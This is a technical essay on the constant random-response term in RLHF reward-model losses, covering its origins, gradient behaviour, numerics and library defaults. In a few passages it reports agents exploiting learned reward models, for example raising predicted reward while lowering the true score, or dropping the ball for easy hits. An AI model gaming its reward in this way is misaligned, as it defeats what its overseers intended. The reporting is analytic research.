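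In 1994, Harless and Camerer assumed that a person has a definite preference between two lotteries but picks the one they like less with the same probability in every pair. Economists call this error a tremble. In the same year, Hey and Orme instead added random noise to the difference in utility between the lotteries, much as Thurstone had done with handwriting, so errors become rarer as the difference grows. Economists call this Fechner noise, after the nineteenth-century founder of psychophysics.

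Unlike the mixture likelihood, a tremble on its own assumes the same error rate for nearly equal options as for very unequal ones. If the error rate is 10%, two answers to the same question will differ with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% for every pair. An experimenter can reject the tremble-only model by showing that people change their answers more often when the options are nearly equal.

The choice of error model also affects what an economist concludes about preferences. Suppose a person chooses between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and later between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The second pair divides the first pair's probabilities by four, so under expected utility theory the difference in utility is also a quarter as large, and the person should prefer the same prize in both pairs. If the person prefers the $3,000 prize and the utility differences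 are 2 and 0.5, logistic noise leads them to pick the $3,000 option 88% of the time in the first pair and 62% in the second. The probability of choosing $3,000 in the first pair and $4,000 in the second is 33%, while the probability of the reverse is only 7%.

With a constant tremble and fixed preferences, the two combinations would be equally common. An economist who assumed trembles would therefore read the 33% and 7% as evidence against expected utility theory, while one who assumed Fechner noise could explain the same percentages within the theory.

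*A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice* (Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden, 2002) compared these error models with a third, called random preference. In this model, a person has a range of possible preferences and randomly draws one for each choice, so they may be cautious in one choice and bolder in the next. Random preference cannot explain every mistake. If two lotteries offer the same odds but one pays $10 and the other $5, anyone who prefers more money will choose the first, however cautious or bold they are. Choosing the second must be some other kind of error, such as a tremble.

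The data came from two groups of 46 people, each of whom made 90 choices between pairs of lotteries. Loomes and colleagues combined various error models with expected utility theory and with rank-dependent theory, which lets people give extra weight to some outcomes, such as the worst. The best-fitting model combined rank-dependent theory, random preference and a tremble. So the constant error was useful when added to errors that depend on the options, as it is in the mixture likelihood.

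Trembles also became less frequent as people gained experience, and their choices moved closer to expected utility theory. So a tremble rate can change over time even if it doesn't depend on the options. A single rate fitted to all 90 choices will be too low for the early ones and too high for the late ones.

### Whether lapses are independent

The usual lapse model assumes that each trial has the same chance of a lapse, whatever happened on the trial before. Kuss and colleagues warn that this assumption leaves out learning and other changes over time, and that it suits well-trained observers better than beginners. In *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested the assumption on long records of choices.

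Their main data came from 37 mice that had learned a visual task. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to indicate the side. It received water for a correct answer and a burst of noise for a wrong one. Lapses can make up 10% to 20% of all trials in rodent experiments, so the data contained many of them.

Ashwood and colleagues began with the classic lapse model, in which the probability of choosing right is

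(1 − γ_R − γ_L)·σ(w·x) + γ_R.

Here w·x is a weighted sum of the stimulus strength and other influences, and γ_R and γ_L are the probabilities of choosing right or left without regard to that sum. When γ_R and γ_L are both λ/2, this is the mixture likelihood. Two separate rates allow for an animal that favours one side when it isn't paying attention.

They compared it with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the animal is always in one of a few states that the experimenter cannot observe. Each state has its own logistic curve, and the probability of moving to another state depends on the current one. The classic lapse model is a special case with two states, in which the animal has the same chance of entering the lapse state on every trial.

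The three-state model predicted held-out choices better than the classic lapse model for all 37 mice. In one state, which the researchers called "engaged", choices depended strongly on the stimulus. In the other two, the mouse was strongly biased towards choosing left or right. One mouse was correct on 80% of its trials overall, but on 90% when engaged and on about 60% in each of the biased states. The typical mouse stayed engaged for 24 trials at a time and biased for 12 or 13. If lapses were independent and occurred on 20% of trials, a run of them would last only 1.25 trials on average.

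Response times, which the researchers had not used to fit the model, supported the distinction between engaged and biased states. In every mouse, they were distributed differently in the two kinds of state, and the slowest responses came in the biased states. A model with abrupt switches in strategy also predicted the choices better than one in which the strategy drifted gradually.

In a second experiment, by other researchers, mice reported whether a light was flashing faster or slower than 12 times a second. The lapses again came in long runs, but many of these mice started a session in a biased state and took more than 50 trials to settle down. They also had a fourth strategy of repeating whichever choice had just earned a reward.

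The psychometric function does not show whether lapses occur independently or in long disengaged periods. Ashwood and colleagues give an example in which the two produce indistinguishable curves, and only the order of the trials can reveal the difference. A constant rate can therefore match the average proportion of errors and still be wrong for every stretch of trials. Suppose an observer answers half of the trials at random during one fifth of a session and none during the rest. The average random-response rate is 10%, but treating an answer from the attentive four fifths as if it had a 10% chance of being random would be a mistake, because none of those answers are random.

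Other researchers dispute that such errors come from inattention. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* attributes them to animals trying the other option to learn whether it is rewarded. That study also counts errors as lapses only if they would persist at any stimulus strength, because even the easiest stimulus in an experiment can be too hard for an animal. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* proposes that an animal influenced by its previous trials can produce a curve with the same low ceiling. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making*, a later analysis of 123 mice, found two engaged and two disengaged states and modelled the switches between them using the animal's past choices and rewards.

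The results for people were less clear. Ashwood and colleagues also analysed 27 people who judged which of two clouds of moving dots moved more coherently. For 24 of them, a model with two or three lasting states fitted better than the classic lapse model, and the median number of switches was six per session. But in the two-state model that suited most participants, people paid attention to the dots in both states and leaned towards a different answer in each.

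A temporary leaning of this kind mostly affects close comparisons. If a labeller favours the left option by one unit of reward, the probability of choosing it rises from 50% to 73% when the two options are equal. When the right option is better by 6 units, the probability of wrongly choosing the left rises only from 0.2% to 0.7%, whereas a 10% random-response rate would raise it to 5%.

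## 2017: the assumption that one label in ten is random

When Christiano and colleagues trained their reward model, they allowed for a constant error rate by assuming that people answered 10% of comparisons at random. They used the same figure for every task and labeller, and report no measurement to support it.

### The contractors and the ensemble

Most of the labels came from contractors who had never seen the tasks. Each contractor read one or two sentences about what the agent should do and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the instructions were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to look at its height if the two clips were roughly tied. Contractors for the Atari games first had to play the game for five minutes.

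The labellers could answer with the arrow keys: left or right to choose a clip, up for a tie and down for "can't tell". They worked quickly, so some wrong key presses seem inevitable. A labeller can hit the wrong arrow as easily on an obvious pair as on a close one.

These labels trained an ensemble, normally of three reward models. Each model learned from its own random resample of the labels, and the program rescaled each model's outputs separately before averaging them. Each model summed its predicted rewards over a clip. Atari clips had 25 steps, so a difference of 0.4 per step produced a gap of 10 between two clips. Modest differences in reward per step can therefore add up to a gap so large that the softmax assigns almost no probability to a labelling error.

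The program also used the ensemble to choose which pairs the contractors saw. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and sent out those on which the three reward models disagreed most. This should reduce the number of easy pairs, since the models will usually agree when one clip is clearly better, but it cannot remove them all. A quarter of the robotics labels, and the first 500 in each Atari run, compared clips from an untrained agent. A pair that looked uncertain when the contractor saw it may also have a large predicted gap later, when the reward models have improved but are still training on the old label.

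### The floor and the ceiling

The paper's reason for the term is that "human raters have a constant probability of making an error", even when the difference in reward is extreme. This is the psychologists' lapse rate under another description, although the paper doesn't mention that literature. With λ = 0.1, the mixture likelihood is

P = 0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05.

The reward model's probability for a label stays between 0.05 and 0.95, however large the gap in reward. The loss for a single label therefore lies between −log 0.95 ≈ 0.05 and −log 0.05 ≈ 3.00, whereas under the plain softmax it can grow without limit.

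Christiano and colleagues describe the adjustment only in words, and their appendix on training does not say how they coded it. The formula appears in a follow-up paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which puts 0.9 times the softmax probability plus 0.05 into the cross-entropy. The 2017 code probably did the same, because Leike, Legg and Amodei worked on both papers and the follow-up reused the earlier configuration of the Atari reward model. Ibarz and colleagues give a more practical reason for the adjustment, which is to stop the reward model from overfitting to labels that may be wrong. Matthew Rahtz, a programmer who reproduced the 2017 system, says in the notes to his code that he couldn't see how to add the adjustment so that it affected the gradients, so he used the softmax directly.

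The formula divides random answers evenly between the two clips. A contractor pressing keys at random could also have pressed the keys for "tie" or "can't tell", but the formula doesn't account for this.

### What the softmax learns from labels with random answers

Suppose contractors answer 10% of comparisons at random, and someone fits a reward model to their labels with the plain softmax. Even on the most lopsided pair, only 95% of labels will favour the better clip. The softmax can reproduce 95% agreement only with a gap of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, so no pair considered alone can appear to have a larger gap. The table gives the gap that the softmax would infer for several true gaps, assuming unlimited labels on each pair.

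| True reward gap | Labels for the better clip | Gap inferred by the softmax | Inferred gap as a share of the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.8% | 0.89 | 89% |
| 2 | 84.3% | 1.68 | 84% |
| 3 | 90.7% | 2.28 | 76% |
| 4 | 93.4% | 2.65 | 66% |
| 6 | 94.8% | 2.90 | 48% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 2.94 | 29% |

Contractors usually label a pair only once, and an agreement rate cannot be estimated from one label. But a reward network has to give similar clips similar scores, so it effectively pools the labels on similar pairs. The percentages in the table apply to each group of similar pairs.

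Pairs also constrain each other, because the same set of rewards has to fit all of them. Suppose an agent playing the Atari game BeamRider shoots no enemy ships in one clip, one in a second and two in a third, and each ship is worth 3 units of reward to the contractors. The gap in reward is then 3 between neighbouring clips and 6 between the first and the last. With 10% random answers, the labels agree with the true order 90.7% of the time for each neighbouring pair and 94.8% of the time for the first and last clips.

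The reward model has to find a single number d, the reward for one ship. If it sees only the two neighbouring pairs, the softmax fit gives d = 2.28, as in the table. That value would predict 99.0% agreement on the easiest pair, where the real figure is 94.8%, and the softmax charges heavily for the unexpected errors. When the contractors label all three pairs equally often, the best fit satisfies

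σ(d) + σ(2d) = 0.907 + 0.948,

which gives d ≈ 1.95. The result fits none of the pairs well. It predicts 87.5% agreement on the neighbouring pairs, which is too low, and 98.0% on the easiest one, which is too high.

If a clip with three ships is added and all six pairs are labelled equally often, the estimate falls again, to 1.66. Only the share of easy comparisons has changed, and the contractors' values are the same as before. Wichmann and Hill found the same pattern with simulated observers, where the errors in the estimates were largest when the experiment included very easy trials.

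The mixture likelihood with λ = 0.1 gives d = 3 in all of these cases because it accounts for the errors on the easy pairs.

The mixture still cannot make easy pairs informative about the size of the reward gap. With 10% random answers, a gap of 6 gives 94.8% agreement and a gap of 8 gives 95.0%. Separating the two by two standard errors would take about 50,000 labels on such pairs, compared with about 2,000 if the contractors never answered at random. The mixture recovers the value of 3 mainly from the neighbouring pairs, and it keeps the easiest pair from distorting the estimate.

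The result also depends on using the right rate. If contractors really answer 20% of comparisons at random and the reward model assumes 10%, a true gap of 3 appears as 2.22, and no single pair can appear to have a gap above 2.83. If only 5% of answers are random, the same assumption makes a gap of 3 appear as 3.78. Any pair with a true gap above about 3.6 then gets more than 95% agreement, the formula's upper limit, so the fit keeps widening the gap until a penalty on large weights or the other pairs stop it.

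### When the compression matters

An agent that simply maximises reward behaves the same way if every reward is multiplied by two thirds. In the BeamRider example, lowering the value of a ship from 3 to 1.95 would not change the agent's behaviour if all other rewards shrank in proportion.

Christiano and colleagues removed differences of this kind by rescaling the predicted rewards to a standard deviation of 1 on the robotics tasks and 0.05 on Atari. The scale mattered because they also gave the agent an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping its actions varied. The bonus was a fixed amount, so halving the other rewards would have doubled its relative weight. Ibarz and colleagues chose the same value of 0.05 by experiment and rescaled every 100,000 steps, noting that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of the reward.

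Rescaling does not help when some rewards have shrunk more than others, because it leaves their ratios unchanged. Suppose that shooting a ship is worth 1 and getting shot is worth −6. If contractors compare clips that differ in only one of these events, fitting the softmax to their labels gives 0.89 for the ship and −2.90 for getting shot. The contractors would accept a hit only for more than six ships, but an agent trained on the inferred rewards would accept one for four. Direct comparisons of four ships against one hit would correct the ratio, but a 1.7-second clip may rarely contain that many events.

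The usual check on a reward model, the proportion of labels it predicts correctly, would not reveal this. The inferred rewards still put every one of these single-event pairs in the right order, so their accuracy is as high as that of the true rewards. Rahtz describes a related problem in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*. His training runs failed for a couple of months because of mistakes in normalising the rewards and the pixel data, but his reward model's accuracy looked fine throughout.

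Rewards can be compressed for reasons unrelated to random answers. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a comparison of rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as a comparison of 10 and 100, so the reward model can learn the difference only if its training data includes clips with rewards in between. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, bringing a full load of divers to the surface gives far more points than shooting enemies. The labels did not convey this difference accurately, even though they came from an error-free program and the loss included the 10% term. The agent scored about 500 points, compared with 12,400 for the same algorithm trained on the true score. Ibarz and colleagues mainly blame another change to the game, which left the agent with little penalty for running out of air, but they count the poorly conveyed difference in reward size as a second cause.

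Even uniform shrinkage can matter with language models. Training usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, with a strength β that the developer sets. The policy that best balances reward against this penalty multiplies the starting model's odds of giving one answer rather than another by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in their rewards. With β = 1, a difference of 3 multiplies the odds of the better answer by 20, but a difference of 1.95 multiplies them by only 7. Moving the average reward to zero, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, does not correct the shrinkage.

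A developer who picks β by looking at the results will compensate for uniform shrinkage without noticing, since multiplying all rewards by 0.65 has the same effect as dividing β by 0.65. A developer who reuses β from a project whose labellers were more or less careful would get a different amount of drift.

### No experiment removed the term

Christiano and colleagues say that three modifications helped in early experiments: the 10% term, the ensemble and a set of measures against overfitting. According to the paper, section 3.3 analyses all three.

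That section is an ablation study, which changes or removes one component at a time to see how much it contributes. The study tests six changes: choosing pairs at random instead of by disagreement, training a single reward model instead of an ensemble, collecting labels only at the start of training, dropping the penalty on large network weights, shortening the clips to a single step (on the robotics tasks only), and replacing comparisons with the true total reward of each clip. None of them removes the 10% term, so the published evidence for it is the remark about early experiments, for which the paper gives no numbers.

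A seventh variant without the term would not have shown how well the term handles human mistakes, because all the ablation runs used labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The true random-response rate in those labels was zero, so any change in performance would have reflected only the term's side effects on training. Each run used 700 labels on the robotics tasks and 5,500 on Atari, with results averaged over five and three runs respectively. A proper test would compare the loss with and without the term on the same labels, with a known rate of random answers.

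Several earlier studies had evaluated methods only with an error-free labeller, which *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, calls unrealistic. Its simulated labellers can reverse a label with a fixed probability ε, give more weight to the end of a clip, or choose with softmax noise.

The three reviews that the conference published with the 2017 paper don't mention the 10% term. One reviewer asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one, which is relevant to the concern about uneven compression. The paper reports the agents' scores, but an agent can score well with a somewhat distorted reward. Ibarz and colleagues made the comparison the following year by plotting learned rewards against true ones. With error-free labels, the two agreed reasonably well in most games, especially over long stretches of play. They did not repeat the comparison without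 the 10% term.

### Human labels compared with error-free ones

Christiano and colleagues also trained agents on human labels, which contain mistakes. On the robotics tasks, 700 human labels were typically only slightly less effective than labels from the error-free program. Depending on the task, a human label was between half as useful and equally useful as one from the program. On the Ant task, human labels did much better than the program's, apparently because the contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which helped the agent learn.

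On most Atari games, human labels did as well as or slightly worse than the same number of synthetic labels, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. The longer version of the paper, but not the conference version, suggests three possible causes for the shortfall: labelling mistakes, inconsistency between contractors working on the same run, and an uneven rate of labelling, which concentrated the labels on a few parts of the game. Both versions suggest that short clips of Q*bert may be confusing, which would explain why the agent never got past the first level with human labels. In Enduro, a racing game, training on human labels worked better than training on the true score, because contractors rewarded any progress towards passing other cars as well as the passing itself.

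These comparisons are too rough to reveal a constant error rate. Each human result comes from a single run, and the authors labelled two of the robotics tasks because time was short. All the human runs presumably included the 10% term, so comparing them can't reveal its effect. If the assumption was right, random answers reversed about 35 of the 700 robotics labels and 275 of the 5,500 Atari labels, but the paper does not report a count.

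Human and synthetic labels can also differ when nobody makes a mistake. In the follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues, human labels did clearly worse than synthetic ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In the first two games, the labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although dying carries no penalty in the game score, and the agent became passive. A random-response term does not correct for these or other consistent biases.

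The follow-up reports that its human labellers made mistakes between 5% and 10% of the time. If all of these mistakes came from random answers, the random-response rate would be between 10% and 20%, so the assumed 10% is at the low end. But some of the mistakes must have been on close pairs, where the softmax already accounts for them, and the paper does not separate mistakes on easy pairs from those on hard ones.

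Ibarz and colleagues tested how much harm such mistakes do by adding labelling errors to the program's answers at several rates. Error rates of 5% to 10% made little difference in most games but did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are rare in that game, so many pairs of clips contain no reward and end in a tie, which leaves few informative labels to outweigh the wrong ones. The standard reward model already included the 10% term, so the term was not enough to protect training there. The experiment doesn't show whether the term is why the other games tolerated the errors.

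## Since 2017: the random-response term in the loss, the gradient and the software

The 10% term hardly changes how most labels affect training, but labels that contradict a confident prediction lose almost all of their influence on the reward model. The derivative of the loss shows why, and also shows when the term can do harm.

### The gradient weight with random answers

If the labeller answers at random with probability λ, the model gives the observed label a probability of

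P = (1 − λ)σ(Δ) + λ/2,

and the loss for that label is

L = −log[(1 − λ)σ(Δ) + λ/2].

The slope of σ(Δ) is σ(Δ)σ(−Δ), and λ/2 is a constant, so

dP/dΔ = (1 − λ)σ(Δ)σ(−Δ).

Dividing this by P gives the derivative of log P, which is the gradient weight:

−dL/dΔ = σ(−Δ) · (1 − λ)σ(Δ) / [(1 − λ)σ(Δ) + λ/2].

The factor σ(−Δ) is the label's weight under the plain logistic loss. The fraction that multiplies it, q, is the probability that the labeller was attentive, given the label and the model's current reward gap. It follows from Bayes' rule. The labeller is attentive with prior probability 1 − λ. An attentive labeller gives this label with probability σ(Δ), and one who answers at random gives it with probability ½. The gradient weight is σ(−Δ)·q.

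So a training step with the mixture likelihood is an ordinary logistic step with each label weighted by q. The program recalculates q at every step as the predicted rewards change, without having to classify any label as random or not.

The formula also shows how the random-response term affects the gradients, which Rahtz could not see when he wrote the notes to his code, *learning from human preferences*. The constant λ/2 vanishes from the derivative of P, which may have confused him. But the loss is the logarithm of P, so its derivative has P in the denominator, which still contains the constant. A later update to the notes refers readers to another entry on the project's page.

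### Labels that contradict the model

The table gives the gradient weight of a single label with λ = 0.10.

| Reward gap Δ | Weight, plain loss | Probability that the labeller was attentive (q) | Weight, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.99995 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.94 | 0.045 |
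| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.95 | 0.00004 |

Under the mixture, labels that agree with the model lose only 5% to 10% of their weight. As a label contradicts the model more strongly, its weight rises towards 1 under the plain loss, but under the mixture it peaks at 0.63 when Δ is about −1.5 and then falls. At Δ = −2.8, the label is as likely to be random as attentive. Below about −5, the weight shrinks by a factor of nearly e each time Δ falls by 1.

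Ibarz and colleagues trained their reward model on batches of 16 pairs. Suppose that 15 labels in a batch agree with the model at a gap of 3, and that one contradicts it at a gap of 10 because the labeller pressed the wrong key. Under the plain loss, the 15 agreeing labels have a combined weight of 0.71 and the mistaken label has a weight of 1.00. Under the mixture, these weights are 0.67 and 0.0008.

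The reward model can also train on the same mislabelled pair many times. Before reinforcement learning began, Ibarz and colleagues trained the reward model for 50,000 batches on the first few hundred labelled pairs. In the runs without automatically generated labels, the model therefore trained on each pair well over a thousand times. A network can memorise a wrong label under those conditions, which fits their stated reason for including the random-response term, to guard against overfitting.

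According to Lambert, language model developers also usually train for a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting. A wrong label is harder to memorise when it appears only once, but wrong labels still shrink the reward gaps between the two responses in easy pairs.

The mixture does not prevent the network from memorising wrong labels either. A new network predicts similar rewards for everything, so Δ starts near zero, where right and wrong labels both have a weight of 0.45. A wrong label loses its influence only after labels on similar pairs have pushed its Δ well below zero. If the network is flexible enough to fit each pair separately, the other labels don't push Δ down, and the wrong label keeps its weight until the network has fitted it.

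### When the model is confidently wrong

The probability q is only as accurate as the reward gap used to calculate it. If the model assigns a much higher reward to the worse response, it treats the correct label as random.

Suppose a correct label contradicts the model at Δ = −10, and training changes the gap directly in small steps proportional to the gradient weight. Bringing the gap to zero then takes 112 times as many steps under the mixture as under the plain loss. It takes 2.5 times as many from −5 and 1.4 times as many from −3. The mixture therefore slows the correction of moderate errors only slightly, but an extreme error may not be corrected before training ends.

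This is unlikely at the start of training, when all the predicted gaps are small, but more of a concern later if the agent discovers behaviour unlike anything in the labelled clips. In one experiment, Ibarz and colleagues froze trained reward models and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found behaviour that raised the predicted reward while lowering the true score. When labelling continued during training, new labels could count against such behaviour.

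Those corrective labels contradict the reward model's predictions, so the mixture reduces their weight. The loss in these experiments included the 10% term, yet persistent exploitation appeared only when the labels were frozen. The predicted reward gaps on the relevant pairs were probably not large enough for the mixture to remove the corrections' effect.

Methods that discard suspicious labels have a similar problem. *RIME* (2024) filters labels during training and warns that incorrect selections can lead to cumulative errors. Discarding a correct label makes the reward model worse, and the next selection depends on that model. RIME therefore uses a warm start, training the reward model for a while before filtering begins. A warm start could also help with the mixture, for example by training with λ = 0 at first and raising λ later.

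The mixture's loss is not convex, so training can also get stuck in a poor solution. For a single label, the loss is convex when Δ is above about −1.5 and concave below that. Suppose a reward model has one parameter, θ, the reward for each coin an agent collects. One label marks a clip with one more coin as better, and another marks a clip with ten fewer as better.

The plain loss has a single minimum, at θ = −0.28, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point. The minimum is negative because a mistake about ten coins would be much less likely than a mistake about one. The mixture has a minimum in almost the same place, with a total loss of 0.93. But if training starts with θ above about 0.63, the mixture already treats the ten-coin label as random. The one-coin label then pushes θ upwards without limit, and the total loss settles near 3.05. With thousands of labels, the other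 labels would probably prevent this, but the result of training can depend on the starting point even in this simple model.

### Unanimous labels and ties

Neither the mixture nor the plain loss limits the size of the reward gap. When every label agrees with the model, the gradient weight shrinks as Δ grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap.

With the mixture, the loss can keep falling as the gap grows even when the labels on a pair are not quite unanimous. For example, if λ is 0.10 and 19 out of 20 labels favour the same clip, the random-response term can fully account for the dissenting label.

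The rewards therefore need another constraint to keep them finite. Ibarz and colleagues added a penalty proportional to the square of the predicted rewards, alongside their penalty on large network weights. The penalties also affect the gap between the two predicted rewards in a very easy pair, since the labels on such pairs contain almost no information about the size of that gap.

Ties create a different problem. Ibarz and colleagues coded a tie as half a label for each clip and put the mixture probability into both halves of the loss. The loss is still lowest when the two clips have equal predicted rewards. But if the model predicts a gap of 10 on a pair that the labeller called equal, the gradient pulling the gap back towards zero has a size of only 0.0004, compared with 0.50 under the plain loss. It is so small because the random-error term already accounts for the half of the label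 that contradicts the model.

A labeller who presses the key for "equal" may still be paying attention, and ties can be valuable. In *B-Pref*, agents learning a difficult task with a simulated four-legged robot did better with a labeller who called close pairs equal than with one who always picked the better clip. A developer who trusts the ties could use the plain loss for them and the mixture for the other labels.

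### Assuming too high or too low a rate

The assumed rate sets the point at which a contradicting label starts to lose its influence.

| Assumed λ | Size of contradiction at which the label is equally likely to be random or attentive | Weight at Δ = −3 | Weight at Δ = −5 | Weight at Δ = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.3 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.009 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.0008 |
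| 20% | 1.9 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.0004 |

When a label contradicts the model by 10, its weight is below 0.01 at all four rates. The rate matters more for contradictions of 3 to 5. If the true rate is 10%, assuming 1% leaves many random answers with most of their weight, so they continue to compress the fitted gaps. Assuming 20% reduces the weight of attentive labellers' answers that disagree with a mistaken model, and makes the fitted gaps too large.

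Overestimating λ also makes it harder for the model to correct its mistakes. With λ = 0.20, the weight of a single label never exceeds 0.50, and it starts to fall once the model contradicts the label by more than 1.1. A reward model that is still learning will often be wrong by more than that.

### Computing the loss

A program can compute the mixture loss directly from the formula, as long as it calculates σ(Δ) from the difference in returns. If it exponentiates the two returns separately, 32-bit arithmetic overflows once either return exceeds about 88.

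At the other extreme, σ(Δ) is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the computed gradient becomes zero. This happens at a gap of about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 6 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language model training. It does little harm, because agreeing labels have little weight at such gaps.

It is safer to stay in logarithms throughout. Let

x = log(1 − λ) − log(1 + e^(−Δ)) and y = log(λ/2).

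These are the logarithms of the attentive part and the random part of P, so

L = −log(e^x + e^y).

To evaluate this without overflow, take m to be the larger of x and y and compute

L = −m − log(e^(x−m) + e^(y−m)).

Neither exponent is now above zero. Programmers call this the log-sum-exp method. The term log(1 + e^(−Δ)) needs similar care when Δ is very negative, and numerical libraries provide a function for it, usually called logsigmoid or softplus. At Δ = −1000 with λ = 0.10, x is about −1000.1 and y is about −3.0, so the loss is about 3.0.

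When λ is 5% or 10%, P never gets close to zero, and the direct formula is usually good enough. The logarithmic form matters more when λ is tiny. As λ approaches zero, y goes to minus infinity and the logarithmic form becomes the plain logistic loss, so the same code can compute both losses.

Lambert writes the plain loss for a language model in one line of code, which applies logsigmoid to the difference between the two scores. Adding the random-response term would take one or two more lines.

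### Randomly replacing labels has a different effect

The mixture assumes that labellers answer at random 10% of the time. Replacing each label with a coin flip 10% of the time during training, while keeping the plain loss, also affects the gradients, but it is not equivalent to using the mixture.

Since the program reverses only a share λ/2 of the labels, the average loss is

−(1 − λ/2)·log σ(Δ) − (λ/2)·log σ(−Δ).

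With λ = 0.10, that is the cross-entropy for a target of 0.95 for the chosen option and 0.05 for the other. Training towards such a soft target is called label smoothing. Random replacement is therefore label smoothing with extra noise if the program draws new replacements each time it uses a label. If it draws them once and keeps them, the two are equivalent only on average over many such datasets.

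With smoothing, the average gradient weight is σ(−Δ) − λ/2, which for λ = 0.10 is 0.05 below the plain weight at every gap. A label that contradicts the model by a gap of 10 has a weight of 0.95, compared with 0.0008 under the mixture. A label that agrees with the model at a gap of 10 has a weight of −0.05, so it pulls the two rewards closer together. The weight is zero at a gap of 2.94, where training settles if the labels are unanimous.

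The mixture averages the probabilities of an attentive and a random answer and then takes the logarithm, whereas random replacement averages the logarithms. Only the mixture can treat a wrong-looking label on an easy pair as a random answer, because it gives every label a probability above λ/2.

Random replacement also adds errors to data that already contains them. If 5% of the labels on the easiest pairs are already wrong, replacing 10% of all labels with random ones raises the error rate on those pairs to 9.5%, and the reward gap fitted with the plain loss falls from 2.94 to 2.25.

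### An option that is off by default

Researchers can find the mixture in *imitation*, a library by Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) with seven algorithms for learning from demonstrations or preferences, including the 2017 method. They designed it partly to give researchers reliable baselines, and they warn that small implementation details can change results significantly.

In the imitation library, the component that turns two sets of rewards into a preference probability has a setting called noise_prob, which is λ. The documentation defines it as the assumed probability that a preference is uniformly random, and the library uses it to calculate the loss. The default value is 0.0.

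The documentation also describes the library's default preference model and loss function as those of the 2017 paper. As in that paper, the default sums rewards without discounting. But noise_prob is zero by default, so the loss is the plain softmax, without the 10% term. The documentation gives no reason for this choice. A user can restore the term by setting noise_prob to 0.1, which the training script in imitation passes to the preference model.

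Another setting in the library, threshold, clips differences in return at 50 to prevent overflow. Like a random-response term, it sets a minimum probability for any label, but that minimum is about 2 × 10⁻²², which gives a loss of 50, compared with 3 for the 10% term. A wrong label on an easy pair keeps its full weight at gaps of 10, 20 or 40. It loses its influence only beyond 50, where clipping makes the difference constant and its gradient zero.

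Large gaps are not hard to reach in this library because a segment has 100 steps by default. An average difference of 0.1 in predicted reward per step produces a gap of 10. Reaching the clipping point requires an average difference of 0.5 per step.

The library's simulated labeller chooses between clips with softmax noise. A temperature setting controls the amount of noise, but no setting adds answers that ignore the clips. Under the default settings, the simulated labels therefore contain the kind of error that the plain loss assumes, so a test with them cannot show the effect of random errors at a constant rate. The training script accepts a custom labeller, but the user would have to program the random answers into it.

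### Flipped labels in the simulator, a plain loss in the learner

*B-Pref*, by contrast, adds random errors to the labels but trains the reward model with the plain softmax loss. Its simulated labeller chooses between two clips with softmax noise, then reverses any answer other than a tie with probability ε, so the labels follow the mixture with λ = 2ε.

The B-Pref benchmark tests two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is a new implementation of the 2017 method. PEBBLE also trains the agent to explore before any labelling starts and updates the rewards of past experience whenever the reward model changes. B-Pref does not describe either with a random-response term.

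The paper explains that its experiments use the plain loss because they do not assume the learner knows what kind of errors the labeller makes, or how many. It acknowledges that this may lead to poor inferences and suggests that future methods could estimate the labeller's errors. It is fair for a benchmark to withhold the exact error rate from the learner, since developers don't know it for human labellers either.

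In the test called "Mistake", the simulated labeller reverses 10% of labels, which corresponds to a random-response rate of 20%, twice the rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed. The labeller has no softmax noise in this test, so its error rate is 10% on close and easy pairs alike, as in the economists' tremble model. With unlimited labels on a single pair, the plain loss would fit a reward gap of 2.20 whatever the size of the true gap.

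Both algorithms did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often performed poorly with this labeller and with the one that had only softmax noise. The tests covered two walking tasks and two robotic manipulation tasks, with ten runs for each condition. Since B-Pref changes one feature of the labeller at a time, none of its standard tests combines softmax noise with constant errors, the case the mixture describes. The simulator can produce such labels, and the paper says combining features would be straightforward.

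The researchers also tried label smoothing against the corrupted labels and found it ineffective. They suggest studying other remedies, including label flipping. If that means reversing some labels at random during training, it gives the same gradient on average as label smoothing. Testing the mixture loss would be more informative, because that loss treats contradicted labels differently.

B-Pref limits each step's predicted reward to between −1 and 1. This keeps the difference between two clips' total rewards finite, but for 25-step clips it could still reach 50, where the loss without a random-response term gives a wrong label its full weight.

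### Other reward-model code

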